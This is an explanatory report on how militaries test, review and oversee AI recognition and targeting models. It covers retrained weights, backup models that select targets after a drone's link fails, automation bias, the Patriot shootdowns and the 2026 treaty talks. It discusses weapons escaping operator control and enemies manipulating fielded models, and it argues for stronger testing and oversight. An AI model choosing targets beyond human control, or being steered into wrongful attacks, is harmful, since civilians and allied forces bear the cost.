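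Over the same period, the office that checks the tests shrank. This office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, independently judges whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He projected savings of $300 million a year. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, doubted that about 30 people could do its work. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. The cyber team was back to nine of its ten positions, but the land warfare team had only five of 19.

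The reorganisation also eliminated the directorate for emerging technologies. Its acting head had sponsored research on testing AI, including *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024).

The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. Some left the oversight list because their testing had ended or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so staff cuts do not explain the whole fall. But the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked expertise in some areas. The armed services still run the tests themselves, but fewer outsiders check them. GAO identified a risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but did not report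 a case of this happening.

### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that military AI is held to weaker standards than other technology that can kill people. They start with the engineer Chauncey Starr, who helped develop nuclear risk analysis during the Cold War and proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people. Starr held that technologists should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no public body has set such a limit for AI, so the companies that sell it have set their own. They also say these companies use terms such as "safety case" for exercises much less rigorous than those engineers use the terms to describe.

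The Pentagon's leaders openly accept more risk in testing. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025. They reply to critics that delay also leads to deaths, because troops without a new defence face attacks it might have stopped. This argument is serious because a late air defence system can leave people exposed to attack, while a nuclear plant that opens a year late rarely does.

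Whether a test is worth the delay depends on numbers that armies seldom publish. Suppose a new system would save two soldiers a month and testing it takes two months. Four soldiers would then die who could have been saved without the delay. If the tests have a one-in-ten chance of exposing a serious fault, testing saves lives on average only if that fault would have killed more than 40 people. A fault in a jammer at a small outpost is unlikely to kill that many, but a fault in a model that helps choose hundreds of targets a day could. This calculation also treats all deaths equally, though soldiers benefit from faster deployment and civilians may bear much of the risk.

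Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They are right that a model with fewer errors than a person can still make worse ones. But a commander has to choose from the options available, and one of those may be a tired soldier with binoculars. Their more convincing point is that nobody has stated an acceptable failure rate. Without one, testers can't work out whether 300 clean trials are enough or whether they need 30,000.

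### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum that applied the argument about delay to systems that detect small drones and jam them or shoot them down. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the department released the memorandum on 2 October. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and approvals to connect tested systems to military networks should take days or weeks instead of months.

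The memo also requires approvers to use existing documentation when another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, configuration or test result, to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. When tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim or time-limited approvals. A joint task force will keep the technical data, hazard assessments and approved safeguards in one place.

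Much of this is sensible. It addresses the duplication that Courtney describes, and a shared store of test data could help a base find out exactly which version another base tested. A time-limited approval also forces somebody to look at the system again.

The riskier provision, in the department's announcement republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, tells services not to repeat a weapons safety review if the system's configuration and use are the same as before, "unless a material change creates a new risk". The announcement does not define a material change.

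Hegseth issued a corrected counter-drone memo dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to the memo's footnote, it was updated to remove language about a particular deputy general counsel. Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser instead, and the correction removes a line on coordinating fielding reviews with that deputy. None of the reported corrections defines a material change. Under the corrected memo, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

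### When only the weights differ

Suppose a base has an approved system that uses a camera and a detector to find drones, and the manufacturer sends a retrained detector. Only the weights differ, while the camera, computer, gun and program code are the same. A parts list would show almost no change, even though the weights determine what the system treats as a drone.

Much depends on what "configuration" covers. If it includes the weights, every update creates a new configuration, and the memo's rule does not prevent a new review. If it covers only the hardware and the main software version, an official could treat the updated system as the one already approved.

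Whether an updated model needs testing again depends on how its behaviour has changed and what the system does with its output. Counting the changed weights would not help, because changing nearly all of them can be harmless and changing one can ruin a model. An updated model might detect 200 more drones in every 10,000 but mistake a light aircraft for a drone where the old version did not. That error is a nuisance if the system only alerts a guard, but the change is plainly material if the system aims a gun.

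Officials can't know whether new weights create a new risk until somebody has tested them, so a rule that requires testing only after a new risk appears is circular. A better rule would treat every change of weights as material until a fixed set of regression tests shows otherwise. The department could set the limits in advance, for example by allowing no new errors on pictures of crewed aircraft. Even if the model made no errors on 3,000 pictures, the result would support only the claim that its error rate is below one in 1,000. Near an airport with 500 flights a day, that rate could still mean a false identification every two days.

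The same reasoning applies to other changes, including some that leave the model untouched.

| What changed | Earlier results that still help | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tests of the hardware and interlocks | Recognition in old and new conditions, then some full trials |
| Compression or chip | Tests of the camera and gun | Each answer against the previous version's, and speed |
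| Camera or its software | Tests of the gun and interlocks | Recognition on images from the new camera |
| Place, season or enemy | Tests of the hardware within its limits | Recognition and false alarms on local images |
| Role, from alerting a guard to aiming a gun | Recognition tests in the same conditions | The whole system, without a guard's check |

Of the changes in the table, a new place, season or enemy is the easiest to overlook, because there is no supplier update that might prompt a review. A drone detector approved at a desert base keeps the same weights when another base installs it beside a coastal airfield full of gulls. An official could consider the system, configuration and use case unchanged, and the threat from drones may well be the same too.

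The process also encourages a narrow reading of "material". An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, and if no decision comes within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. No public account of the memo mentions a similar duty to explain why a change was too small to need a review.

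## Who is in control when an old model is running?

Test results protect people only if the commander using the weapon knows what the tests covered and can act on the results. The table gives invented answers to a commander's questions about a dozen small attack drones.

| Question | A useful answer | A true but useless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version is running? | Version 4 on nine drones, version 3 on the other three | "They're all approved" |
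| What was it tested for? | Armour and trucks in open fields, in summer, within 600 metres | "It's 94% accurate" |
| How do we stop it? | The pilot's abort switch, while the radio link holds | "A human supervises it" |
| What happens if the link drops? | It continues to a marked target, or turns back if nobody has marked one | "It has a backup" |

If she gets the useful answers, she can hold back the three drones that have the old version, or keep all 12 away from a town. Otherwise, she can only decide whether to launch.

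### The last 16 to 20 seconds

If a drone attacking at 25 metres a second loses its link 400 to 500 metres from the target, the operator can't intervene during the last 16 to 20 seconds before it arrives. In that time, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 220 to 280 metres, so a family driving two streets away when the operator marked the target could be next to it at impact.

Even with a working link, the operator loses control before impact. If the video delay, recognising a mistake and pressing the abort switch take four seconds in total, she cannot act in time on anything that appears in the last 100 metres. The drone also needs room to turn away, so her control ends even earlier.

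Better guidance can lengthen the time a drone flies without human control. The makers of one Ukrainian drone say its pilot can lock on to a target from a kilometre away. If the link failed at that moment, a drone flying at 25 metres per second would be out of the pilot's control for the 40 seconds it took to reach the target.

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when its link to the operator fails. If it continues to the marked target, it carries out a person's decision but can't respond to an approaching car. If it always breaks off, the enemy can stop every attack by jamming. If it looks for a new target, the model selects whom to attack. Any fault in an old recognition model matters most in this last case.

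### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

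The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in use worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much tighter, based on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's identification transponder sent no valid reply, probably because its power supply had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about other air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

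On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had shown the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without meaning them to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and the missiles launched. The officer had the authority to stop the engagement but did not realise what the order would do.

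In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

It also pointed out how often a rare error could occur. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were about 60 Patriot batteries, giving about 2.46 million possible pairings of a flight and a battery. If one in a million pairings led to a wrongful engagement, two or three would be expected. Most batteries never detected most flights, so the true error rate per encounter was probably higher, but a peacetime trial with a few hundred flights could still easily have missed the error.

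The Patriot's criteria were reused settings, not a learned model, and were written for worldwide use but applied in one country. Having a person in the loop did not prevent the Patriot from shooting down the Tornado, because that person had almost no information except what the computer supplied.

### How readily do people accept a machine's suggestion?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about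 65% of the time.

These figures suggest how an ageing model can go from helpful to harmful. Suppose 1,000 events occur, people without an aid miss 3% of them, and people with one respond to every event it reports but miss 41% of those it doesn't.

| Events the aid reports | Missed by people with the aid | Missed by people without it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21 | 30 |
| 85% | 62 | 30 |

Using the aid becomes worse than having no aid once it reports fewer than about 93% of events. This calculation assumes that users keep trusting the aid as it declines. Some would notice the decline and check more, but they would have few chances to notice if the model fails only in unusual conditions.

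Experience does not remove the problem. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), airline pilots in a simulator received a false warning of an engine fire, and all of them shut down the engine although other instruments showed no fire. In a later experiment, Skitka's group found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias led participants to follow fewer wrong suggestions from the automation, but they missed just as many events that it failed to report.

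The large study closest to military identification is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft as friend or foe with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge were most prone to trust it too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short course for new drone crews might therefore increase their confidence in a model faster than their ability to judge it. The participants were not in combat, though, and its pressure could change their behaviour in either direction.

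### What the American directive requires

The main American rules on control are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Its central requirement is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive does not ban particular kinds of weapon, although, according to Lawfare, many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it does. It also does not contain the phrase "human in the loop".

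Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying "appropriate levels" when it revised the directive. American officials have defended the flexible wording because the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons. A ship's gun that intercepts missiles has to react faster than a person can, while a drone looking for trucks usually doesn't. The argument is sound, but the flexible wording makes the rule hard to enforce unless the department states the appropriate level for each weapon.

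Several lesser-known provisions of the directive apply better to old and backup models. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A weapon without a communications link can only terminate the engagement. The operator's display must also provide "transparent feedback on system status". Showing which model is active would be a natural way to meet this requirement, though the directive doesn't specifically require it. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2023 text added a requirement that the relevant personnel be able to understand and audit the technology and data sources, and connects this requirement to deep learning.

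The directive's rules on testing after changes apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Testers must look for new "operating states" and examine how the weapon behaves in each, as determined by the Pentagon's test director. A change in how the weapon moves from one state to another, such as adding a backup model that takes over when the link fails, may require new operational tests of the whole system. The director's office, which lost most of its staff in 2025, decides whether those tests are needed.

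The directive requires "appropriate" anti-tamper mechanisms in hardware and software, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could do. It does not specify which mechanisms, so a cheap drone may have much weaker protection than a cruise missile even if both carry the same model.

When an autonomous weapon needs senior review, an earlier approval no longer holds if the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. This is a better test than the "material change" in the September counter-drone memorandum, because it covers an unchanged model used in a new place. But it has two large gaps. Most weapons for which a human selects the target need no senior review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

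Commanders also have a duty to use a weapon consistently with its design, testing and certification, which they can do only if someone tells them what the tests covered. Before approving an autonomous weapon for service, senior officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use.

That kind of monitoring is not yet routine in the Pentagon's AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, describes a survey in which Congress's audit office questioned officials from ten of more than 300 projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The Pentagon division that helps teach its responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its ten positions by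 February. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate, and some were at an early stage, but one would expect these officials to know whether their projects would be monitored.

The 2012 version of the directive also had an explicit rule for lost communications. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its link, the rule barred it from attacking targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 text omits this rule, though its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon implies much the same limit. An explicit rule would be easier for a designer or tester to check.

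The directive probably does not cover software that only recommends targets, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. That would bring Maven under rules on testing and human judgment, but officials would have to decide where the chain begins, since a weather forecast can also influence a strike.

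### An overdue update and a new command

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated version appears to have been published by early December.

In a letter dated 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the short deadline and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including when AI recommends the targets (Gallego, 2026). He also raised the possibility that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally's civilians, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. An enemy that found a fault in a captured weapon could plausibly use the fault this way, although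 the letter gives no example.

The directive expressly provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* was therefore inaccurate in saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through review, so outsiders can't check how officials apply the directive or whether retraining a model has ever triggered a new review.

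The Joint Staff's targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tool they use. The doctrine is unclassified but not public, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

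Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that developing targets relied less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human work, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period," he added. He declined to discuss Minab.

Responsibility for uncrewed weapons may also move soon. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a memo of 30 November sets target dates of 7 January for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational capability. The National Law Review notes that the president can create the command himself, but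 Congress may have to pass a law to give it the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants.

A single headquarters could keep one register of the model in each drone, which the separate services would struggle to do. The plans published so far emphasise speed and scale. The organisers also want each regional commander to choose a different mix of systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. That makes sense because the Pacific and Europe are different battlefields, but it means more combinations of model, sensor and place need testing.

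Congress may write some of the missing rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would require ways to intervene in or stop an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and gives the Pentagon more discretion. The Senate's rule on manual control would need careful drafting, because nobody can take over a drone that is beyond radio range.

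### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's policy resembles the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or limits set before launch. A British drone without a link to its operators could comply if they had restricted its area, time and targets well enough. The ministry's 2024 rules require each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for dependable AI, so a unit with doubts about an old model has someone to ask.

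Governability, one of six principles of responsible use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy, requires that users be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But each ally approves its own weapons. A drone that one ally considers tested can fly beside another ally's air defences, whose operators may know nothing about its AI model. The Tornado's crew died in a mixed force of this kind.

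In a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons more narrowly, as those that are lethal, act without any human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and develop by learning in ways people did not expect. The paper presents these as features of one category, so a weapon that has only some of them seems to fall outside it. A drone with a frozen old model does not learn in flight, so it would probably fall outside the definition even if nobody could stop it. China considers other autonomous weapons acceptable if they stay under human control, but the paper gives no test for whether they do.

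Neither the NATO principles nor the Chinese paper has a list like the American one of changes that cancel an earlier approval. All three approaches depend heavily on how armed forces interpret the word "control" or "judgment", and outsiders have almost no way to compare how they apply it.

### Do new weights need a new legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member countries that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy, and directive 3000.09 extends these reviews to modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Only a minority of countries are known to carry out such reviews regularly.

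The article does not define "new". In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts existing weapons as new if a state modifies them in a way that alters their function, or if they are modified after an earlier review. A larger warhead clearly qualifies, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether new model weights do.

Those who see no need for a new review can point out that lawyers traditionally ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate by nature. The warhead, range and steering have not changed, and commanders must judge the legality of each attack anyway. If every update required a review, an army that retrains its models every week could have to use a worse model until the review is finished.

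The opposing argument is that a weapon's ability to distinguish soldiers from civilians now depends on its weights. Lawyers who approved a drone because it reliably recognised tanks have no basis for approving a version that also attacks trucks. The same applies when unchanged weights are put to a new use, because a detector that was lawful in a desert without civilians may be unable to tell soldiers from civilians in a city.

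The second argument is stronger for models that select targets than for those that only steer toward a target a person has chosen. A workable compromise would be for lawyers to approve a weapon for certain classes of target, places and maximum error rates. Updates within those limits would need only a test report. The lawyers would have to review the weapon again if an update added a class or exceeded an error limit, or if someone planned to use the old model somewhere new. This depends on testers measuring errors against civilian objects separately.

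The United States is speeding up legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth's September memorandum calls for lawyers to finish within ten days of receiving the information they need, and exempts non-weapon systems, such as passive sensors, from extensive review. Ten days may be enough for a familiar jammer, but the exemption for sensors is riskier if a sensor's recognition model determines what a connected gun fires at.

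### When the supplier, the unit and the commander each chose a part

Suppose a company trains a detector on vehicles in open country and says so in its manual. A unit installs it on a drone with a cheaper camera and lowers the confidence threshold because crews are missing targets. A commander then sends the drone over a town, where it destroys a baker's van. The company never approved that camera, the unit did not expect the drone to fly over a town, and the commander did not know about the threshold, so each can truthfully blame a choice somebody else made.

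The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility for lawful use lies with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". This rules out blaming the software but leaves open which person is responsible. Criminal law is also of limited help, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander's liability for subordinates' crimes usually depends on what the commander knew or should have known. An honest mistake based on bad information is often not a crime. The state remains responsible for violations by its armed forces, but that does not identify whose decision has to change.

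American courts give suppliers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Because the third condition covers only dangers the contractor knows about, it gives a supplier a reason to disclose a model's weaknesses but not to look for them.

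Victims of a wartime mistake have even less chance in court. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, a federal appeals court barred relatives from suing either the government or the companies that had built the ship's combat system, because the claims arose from combat.

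Current reforms make the commander's position harder. Regional commanders will have more systems to choose from, while the Army's testers have orders to accept suppliers' test data "when feasible", as MeriTalk's *Army Overhauls Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery* reports. A commander could therefore become responsible for a combination that only its supplier has tested. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the June memorandum's framework, which includes assurance and accountability, to become contract terms. Those terms could require suppliers to state the conditions under which each version was tested, in a form a commander can use.

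Responsibility would be clearer if one named official had to approve each combination of model, settings, sensor and region. The supplier would answer for weaknesses it concealed, the unit for unapproved changes, and the commander for using the weapon outside the approved conditions. Assigning responsibility in advance may also prevent errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in another experiment that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy. Accountability works only if people have time and independent information, which the Patriot crews mostly lacked.

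### From a conventional fault to a nuclear decision

A faulty model can affect a decision about nuclear weapons even if it isn't connected to one. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) describes how errors in conventional systems could reach nuclear command, control and communications, the network through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. Surveillance software that an enemy has deceived could report preparations for an attack that isn't happening. Failures could also spread through connected conventional forces until a government believes it can no longer defend itself without a limited nuclear strike. Merely believing that an opponent's warning systems are easy to deceive could tempt a state to strike first.

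An old recognition model could start the first of these sequences without any attacker. Many missile launchers look alike, and some can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. If a state introduces a new conventional launcher, an opponent's old model has to assign it to one of its existing classes, perhaps a nuclear one. If ten of these launchers then left their garages for an exercise, the model could report with high confidence that a nuclear force was dispersing.

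Officers caught a comparable error on 9 November 1979, when data from a test scenario entered the live computers of the North American air defence command and appeared on screens as a large Soviet missile attack. They checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. They could do this because the raw data had not passed through the faulty computers. If the same model filtered both the satellite and the radar data, the second source might repeat the first one's error and appear to confirm it.

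Saltini argues from scenarios rather than a record of AI failures, so the argument can't show how likely each scenario is. It does support keeping some warning sources free of shared models, and Saltini also recommends human oversight and a way to return to manual control. The Senate committee's bill would forbid using AI for any decision to start a nuclear launch, but according to Liang, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. A president who personally orders a launch after reading a false report from an old conventional model would comply with the ban.

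## Do international agreements cover these models, and can compliance be checked?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, let alone with the old AI models inside them. The general law of war still applies, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Whatever software a weapon carries, its users must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. For more than ten years, governments have discussed adding rules on autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

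### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. According to A News, it gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

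UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said it left a binding treaty possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), however, regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It also urged governments to act on a resolution calling for them to negotiate an instrument. The month before, 163 states had supported that resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee.

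The General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions do not bind its members. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. By September, 70 of them supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out many of the weapons that matter most. South Africa wants negotiations to begin but has warned against moving the talks outside the convention.

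### Why governments disagree

Supporters of a treaty want rules in place before armies come to depend on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The Pentagon's slow withdrawal of Claude lends their argument some support, because it showed how hard it is to give up a system people use every day.

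At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria's delegation warned that countries could weaken international law by each interpreting it in their own way, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria and six other countries then proposed formal negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press, which draws on Reuters.

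Russia told the September meeting that existing law was sufficient, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to control its own weapons. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the November talks. Existing law does cover every weapon, as Russia argues, but it does not specify how often an army must retest a model or what error rate is acceptable, so each government judges its own old models.

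The United States has consistently opposed fixed phrases such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. In September its delegation asked for a multi-year mandate, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. It also said the experts needed more time to decide when and how states should review modified weapons. That request is reasonable, but the Pentagon's own counter-drone memorandum directs officials to skip repeat reviews and does not define a "material change".

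China supports developing rules within the convention by consensus. India wants any rules to leave room for legitimate research and avoid stigmatising new technology. Ukraine, whose forces use dozens of AI-guided weapons, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua.

### What the experts adopted in September

On 4 September, before the conference, the expert group adopted a set of "elements" for a future instrument after three years of work. The elements have no legal force, but the next two years of talks will probably build on them. They describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirm that humanitarian law applies, require human judgement and control, and include measures to reduce risk and hold people accountable.

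The group removed several provisions at the end. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a revised draft from the day before.

The July draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted version mentions none of the four. A reliability rule could have covered legacy models that new conditions have made unreliable, but the draft apparently required only "adequate" reliability, which would have let each army choose its own error rate.

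An earlier working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), would also have required states to review any modification to a weapon already in service that significantly affected how it identifies, selects or engages targets, or its expected effects. France and the United States both said in September that the review of modified weapons remained unresolved. Under the December wording, a state would have had to review retrained weights that caused a drone to attack different vehicles, but it could have moved an unchanged model from a desert to a city without a review. The Pentagon's directive is stricter on this point for weapons that need senior approval.

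The December draft called for testing through realistic simulations before a weapon enters service and, "as applicable", throughout its life. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the adopted elements still include measures for various stages of a weapon's life. They also require that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. But France said the technical details of testing were missing. Without a retesting interval or a list of events that trigger a new test, a government could argue in 2028 that it still understands a detector it last tested in 2025.

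The December draft also asked states to make sure they could deactivate an autonomous weapon in time, or to give it a way to destroy or disable itself. Human Rights Watch does not list this measure among the deletions, though Panama complained that the final report had lost some practical guidance on human control. The measure is about stopping a weapon during an attack, so it would not require an army to delete an old model from a drone in storage.

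Another clause in the December draft was meant to keep a weapon from significantly changing its own mission settings without a person's involvement, for example by learning in flight. A frozen model does not learn, but a drone that switches to a backup with an older target list may start attacking vehicles that the main model would have ignored. Lawyers could reasonably treat that as a change to the mission. France's list of subjects for further work also included these limits.

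The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a second rule that would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. To illustrate the danger of attacking other objects, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. Although the second rule would not help if a model mistook the bus for a tank, it would suit old models well, because a tank remains a military object from year to year while the use of a bus can change in a day.

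### Models that fall outside

The elements apply to weapons that can choose targets themselves. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* calls this ability the core of the definition, because it distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support software and from weapons that only deliver force against a target a person has already chosen. The elements therefore do not cover many reused and legacy models.

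| Model | What selects the target | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's vision models | A person, from the objects on the screen | Outside |
| Visual navigation on a long-range drone | A person, before launch | Outside |
| A tracker that follows a marked truck after the link fails | A person, before the link fails | Outside |
| A detector that searches an area and attacks "tanks" | The model | Inside |
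| A backup that looks for a new target after the link fails | A person at first, then the model | Probably inside |

The last row depends on whether the definition covers what a weapon can do or only how its crew uses it. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the United States told the expert group that it classifies weapons by how they are used. Under this approach, the same tank-hunting missile is semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at a chosen tank and autonomous when it is sent to find tanks by itself.

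Before the expert group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September, its chair emphasised capability instead. He stated for the record that the definition does not depend on the purpose a weapon was designed for or on its primary function, according to a United Nations transcript. He also distinguished, as the Pentagon's directive does, between a particular formation and a whole category of targets, so an army could not avoid the rules by telling a drone to attack "tanks" and calling that a human selection.

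If a weapon's capability determines whether it is autonomous, a drone whose pilot normally picks every target would count if its stored backup software could pick one after the link failed. This reading is better for safety, since jamming can activate the backup at any time. But many states may resist it because it could also cover ordinary guided weapons that have an unused search mode. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that American policy counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target.

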